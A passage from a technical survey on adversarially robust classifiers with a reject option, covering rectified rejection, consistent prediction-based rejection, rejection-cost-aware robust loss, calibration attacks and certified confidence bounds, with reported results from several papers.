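Pang and colleagues observe that thresholding the probability a network gives to the true class, which they call true confidence, would work far better than thresholding ordinary confidence. They compared the two on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, again with thresholds that passed 95% of correct answers. Under ten steps of PGD, 57.2% of accepted answers were right with ordinary confidence and 88.8% with true confidence.

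When a classifier accepts only answers with confidence above 0.5, true confidence perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones, whatever caused the errors. If an accepted answer is right, its true confidence equals its confidence and so exceeds 0.5. If it is wrong, another class has more than half of the probability, which leaves less than half for the true class.

Computing it requires the true label, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. Rectified rejection tries to predict it instead. A small extra network, attached to the classifier's features, outputs a correction $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the rejection score is

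$$\text{rectified confidence}(x) = A(x)\,\max_k p_k(x)$$

The ideal correction is the true confidence divided by the ordinary confidence, which is 1 for a right answer and smaller for a wrong one. Training minimises a cross-entropy between the rectified and true confidence on adversarial examples, alongside the usual classification loss.

The method has a guarantee that allows for some error in the correction $A(x)$. Suppose $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value, for some $\xi$ below 1, and the classifier first rejects every input on which its confidence is $1/(2-\xi)$ or less. Then, on the remaining inputs, rectified confidence is above 0.5 for every right answer and below 0.5 for every wrong one.

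With $\xi = 0.5$, for example, the first threshold is 0.67 and the correction may be off by up to 0.25. A right answer with confidence 0.7 has an ideal correction of 1, so its rectified confidence is at least $0.7 \times 0.75$, or 0.525. For a wrong answer with the same confidence, the true class has a probability of at most 0.3. The error in the correction can add at most $0.7 \times 0.25$, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.475.

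The guarantee holds only where the correction is accurate, which is much of what an attacker would try to prevent. On a confidently misclassified image, an accurate correction means that the extra network has already detected the mistake. Pang and colleagues point out that a correction better than guessing always satisfies the condition for some $\xi$ below 1. But as $\xi$ approaches 1, so does the first threshold, and almost no input passes it. Nobody can check the condition on a new input either, because that would again require the true label.

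They estimate how hard it is to learn a good correction by dividing its possible values into bands and treating each band as a class. For $\xi = 0.1$ this gives 20 classes. Since one network might reach 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CIFAR-100, they expect between 70% and 90% of test images to meet the condition. The analogy is loose and covers only unmodified images. For all the images an attacker could make from these, they say the relevant comparison is with certified classifiers, whose accuracy is much lower.

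In practice, the method brought small gains. Most experiments used rectified confidence alone, without the first threshold that the guarantee needs. Under 100-step PGD, it raised accuracy on accepted inputs from 57.3% to 58.2% at 8/255 and from 34.8% to 35.3% at 16/255. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy on accepted inputs was 84.3%, far higher than under the weaker PGD attack, because AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails.

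Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks that target the classifier and the rejection score together, and ran each for 500 steps from ten starting points. Rectified rejection still did better than the alternatives. All five attacks used a budget of 8/255, the same as in training, so they did not test stronger perturbations.

Another of their tests measured the smallest L2 change needed to defeat the defence. It was 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone and 3.28 for fooling the rejection rule as well. The second figure overstates the method's robustness, because an attack counted as successful only if its rejection score exceeded the median score on the training set. A rule that passes 95% of correct answers would accept much lower scores.

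Chen and colleagues later attacked rectified rejection by maximising the product of the correction and a wrong class's probability. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold. At 16/255, the figures were 11.3% and 10.5%. The correction therefore gave no clear benefit over the plain threshold once the attacker took it into account.

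### What a rejection costs

All of these evaluations let the classifier reject an altered image for free, even though a rejection may be exactly what the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues therefore attach a cost $\ell(r)$ to rejecting an image that the attacker has moved by a distance $r$. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and the attacker picks whichever allowed version costs most. The average over images is the total robust loss:

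$$L_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{cost}(x')\Big]$$

The loss for rejecting a perturbed image, $\ell$, takes two forms. The step loss is 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 for larger ones. The ramp loss, $(1-r/\varepsilon)^t$, falls gradually as the size of the change, $r$, approaches the budget, $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 0.4 and $t=2$, the ramp loss is 0.56 for rejecting an image changed by 0.1 and 0.06 for one changed by 0.3. The reasoning is that a classifier should be able to handle small changes, while rejection may be the best available response to large ones.

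CCAT does very badly by this standard on SVHN and CIFAR-10 as well as on MNIST. On the first two, Chen and colleagues used the training budget of 8/255 and counted a rejection as a full error if the image had been changed by no more than 5% of that budget. This limit is 0.4/255, less than half of one brightness level in a stored image. CCAT's loss rose to 100% on both datasets. Ordinary adversarial training with a threshold was almost unaffected, with losses of 53.9% on SVHN and 50.1% on CIFAR-10, so networks of this kind seldom reject an image because of so small a change.

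A rejection cost that falls as the change to an image grows makes sense where large changes make the image hard to read. It makes less sense against an attacker who profits from the rejection itself. Suppose a service sends rejected images to staff who can check 500 a day. An attacker who can get any image rejected can fill the queue with harmless ones, and each takes up one place however heavily it was altered. For that threat, the rejection cost should be the same for every size of change and should reflect the cost of a manual check relative to that of an error.

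### Rejecting images whose neighbours get a different answer

Chen and colleagues propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which rejects an image if a few steps of PGD find a nearby image that the network classifies differently. CPR uses an existing adversarially trained network and ignores its confidence. It is a fast, approximate version of the detector in Tramèr's second theorem, with a smaller search distance so that it rejects fewer clean images.

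That distance was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on the two colour datasets. It largely determines what CPR can achieve. If an attacker gets a wrong answer past an exact check, every image within the search distance has the same wrong answer, including one closer to the original by that distance. The error with CPR at a given budget therefore cannot exceed the network's own error at the budget minus the search distance. This reduces a budget of 0.4 on MNIST to 0.3, the budget used in training, but a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 only to 14.6/255.

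The results follow this pattern. The table gives the total robust loss, as a percentage, at the larger budgets of 0.4 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Method | Only clean rejections cost | Rejections within 5% of budget cost | Ramp cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | TRADES with threshold | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 24.5 | 99.4 | 95.5 |
| MNIST | TRADES with CPR | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.8 |
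| SVHN | TRADES with threshold | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 |
| SVHN | CCAT | 94.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | TRADES with CPR | 81.3 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with threshold | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 91.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with CPR | 78.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |

On MNIST, CPR reduces TRADES's loss from 100% to 13.3%. This is slightly above the network's 10.7% error at 0.3 without rejection, probably because 20 steps of PGD sometimes fail to find a neighbour with a different answer. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report that CPR lowers the loss by at least 7.3% in relative terms. With the ramp cost, it falls from 84.9% to 78.7%, so most images remain vulnerable at twice the training budget.

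CPR is hard to attack because the rule includes a search that has no exact gradient. Chen and colleagues ran the search normally when computing the rule's output, but treated it as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients. Their attack then looked for a wrong class with high probability both at the attacked image and at the point the search reached. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with CPR to 57.4%, compared with 60.7% under AutoAttack, which ignores the rule. The approximation is reasonable when the search moves the image by 1.4/255. It is less reliable on MNIST, where the search can move each pixel by 0.1, so the MNIST result most needs an independent test.

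They also ran attacks that aimed only to force a rejection. On MNIST at 0.3, the TRADES network without rejection classified 89.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack. With CPR, wrong answers and rejections of clean images together affected only 4.2% of images, but an attacker for whom a rejection was enough could succeed on 99.6%.

These figures give a rough estimate of when CPR helps at this budget. If each forced rejection is $c$ times as bad as an error, the attacker can cause a loss of $0.042 + 0.954c$ with CPR and 0.107 without it, so CPR is better only if $c$ is below about 0.07. An operator for whom 15 needless checks are worse than one mistake would do better without CPR. At a budget of 0.4, CPR is better by the same calculation for any $c$ below 1, because the network without rejection misclassifies every input.

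The check also slows every prediction by adding PGD steps, ten on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. Building the rejection option into training would avoid this. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2025) studies which losses suit such training, meaning that minimising them also minimises the combined penalty for errors and rejections under attack.

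### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also defeat a rejection rule without changing any answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four ways to do this. Each starts from the class $k$ that the network predicts for the unaltered image and accepts only perturbations that keep $k$ on top. The underconfidence attack minimises the lead of $k$ over the runner-up:

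$$p_k(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(x+\delta)$$

The overconfidence attack minimises $1-p_k(x+\delta)$. Another attack gives each image a random target confidence, which makes the results look more natural. Maximum miscalibration, the most harmful attack, lowers the model's confidence in right answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones.

Obadinma and colleagues prove that a maximum miscalibration attack can raise the expected calibration error of a classifier with accuracy $q$ on $K$ classes to at most $1-q/K$. The error reaches this limit only when every wrong answer has confidence 1 and every right answer has confidence $1/K$. With 90% accuracy and ten classes, the limit is 0.91.

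If the attack fully succeeds, a system with a fixed threshold of 0.6 accepts all of the 10% of answers that are wrong and sends the 90% that are right for manual checking. The total robust loss would count both kinds of mistake, whereas thresholded robust error would leave out the rejected right answers. The full attack needs the true labels, since the attacker must know which answers are wrong. The underconfidence attack doesn't need them, and it is enough to overload the people who handle rejected cases.

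Obadinma and colleagues ran the attacks on convolutional networks and vision transformers, using three image datasets, including one of German traffic signs. They built one version of the attacks on PGD and another on the Square attack. A small number of queries severely distorted confidence. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the attacker changes the links between nodes instead of pixel values.

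One defence that Obadinma and colleagues propose is adversarial training on images from their own attacks. Another, compression scaling, moves low confidences up into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and confident. This can reduce the average calibration error, but it would not help a rejection rule. Raising the confidence of right and wrong answers alike leaves them just as hard to tell apart, and lets more wrong answers pass a threshold chosen beforehand. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested, including their own, still have significant limitations.

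### Bounds on confidence that hold for every attack

A certified bound would settle whether an attack had merely searched badly. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) works with bounds of this sort. For a model output $f$ and a set $B(x)$ of allowed versions of $x$, they satisfy

$$c^{\downarrow} \le \inf_{\tilde x\in B(x)} f(\tilde x), \qquad c^{\uparrow} \ge \sup_{\tilde x\in B(x)} f(\tilde x)$$

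If the upper bound for every wrong class is below the rejection threshold, no attack within the budget can produce a confident error. If the lower bound for the right class is above the threshold, and the threshold is at least one half, no such attack can force a rejection.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain them. It averages the network's output over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If a class has average probability $p$, an L2 perturbation of length $R$ can move it only to a value $p'$ with

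$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma\big)\le p'\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+R/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the right class has probability 0.90, the likeliest wrong class 0.05, and the threshold is 0.6. For $R=\sigma$, the right class cannot fall below 0.61 and no wrong class can rise above 0.26, so the system is safe from both harms. For $R=2\sigma$ the limits are 0.24 and 0.64, and neither guarantee holds any longer. More noise would stretch the safe distance, but it would also blur the image and lower the starting probability of the right class.

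*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses bounds on confidence to limit how much an attack can damage calibration. It assumes that each prediction has a certificate that the predicted label cannot change and another that the confidence stays within a known range. These bounds fit the threat from calibration attacks, but they do not cover images on which the attacker can change the predicted label, which is how new confident errors arise.

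Another approach uses a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) applies this to conformal prediction, which returns a set of classes. It bounds how far an attack can lower the rate at which the set contains the true class, and the bound holds for every perturbation budget at once. This is the most relevant kind of guarantee for attacks stronger than those in training, because no one has to guess the attacker's strength in advance. However, it does not cover confidence in a single answer.

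Confidence could still rank answers under attack if there were a uniform limit on how far any attack could move it. If that limit were 0.15, a right answer at 0.9 would stay above a wrong one at 0.5, because the first could fall only to 0.75 and the second could rise only to 0.65. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* calculated how small the limit would have to be for confidence to stay useful under attack, for 84 combinations of confidence measure and test setting. In 83 of them, attacks moved confidence further than the limit allowed, and in the remaining one no such limit was attainable. A single image is enough to refute a uniform limit, and in the median setting 66% of the images that could be tested exceeded it.

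Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, aim for a bound that works on any trained network. They sort predictions on medical images into bins by confidence, and bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin under L2 perturbations of length up to $R = 0.1$:

$$\text{gap under attack}\;\le\;\text{gap on clean data}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}+L R$$

The middle term accounts for the bin having only $m$ images. With $m = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 0.14. The constant $L$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any image in the bin.

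Despite its name, this is an estimate, not a certificate. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the slope only at the image itself, which is a first-order approximation. A network whose output is flat at the image but confident in a small region nearby would get a small $L$ and a reassuring bound, so the method can miss the same failures as a gradient attack. The middle term covers the chance error from a small sample, but not the drop in accuracy when an attacker changes the answers.

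The tests support this. On data similar to that used to fit the bounds, between 90% and 99% of bins stayed within them for two of the vision transformers, depending on the attack. For a convolutional network tested on images from a different source, only 23% of bins stayed within the bounds under PGD. These were standard attacks designed to change the label, so an attack aimed at confidence could break more of the bounds.
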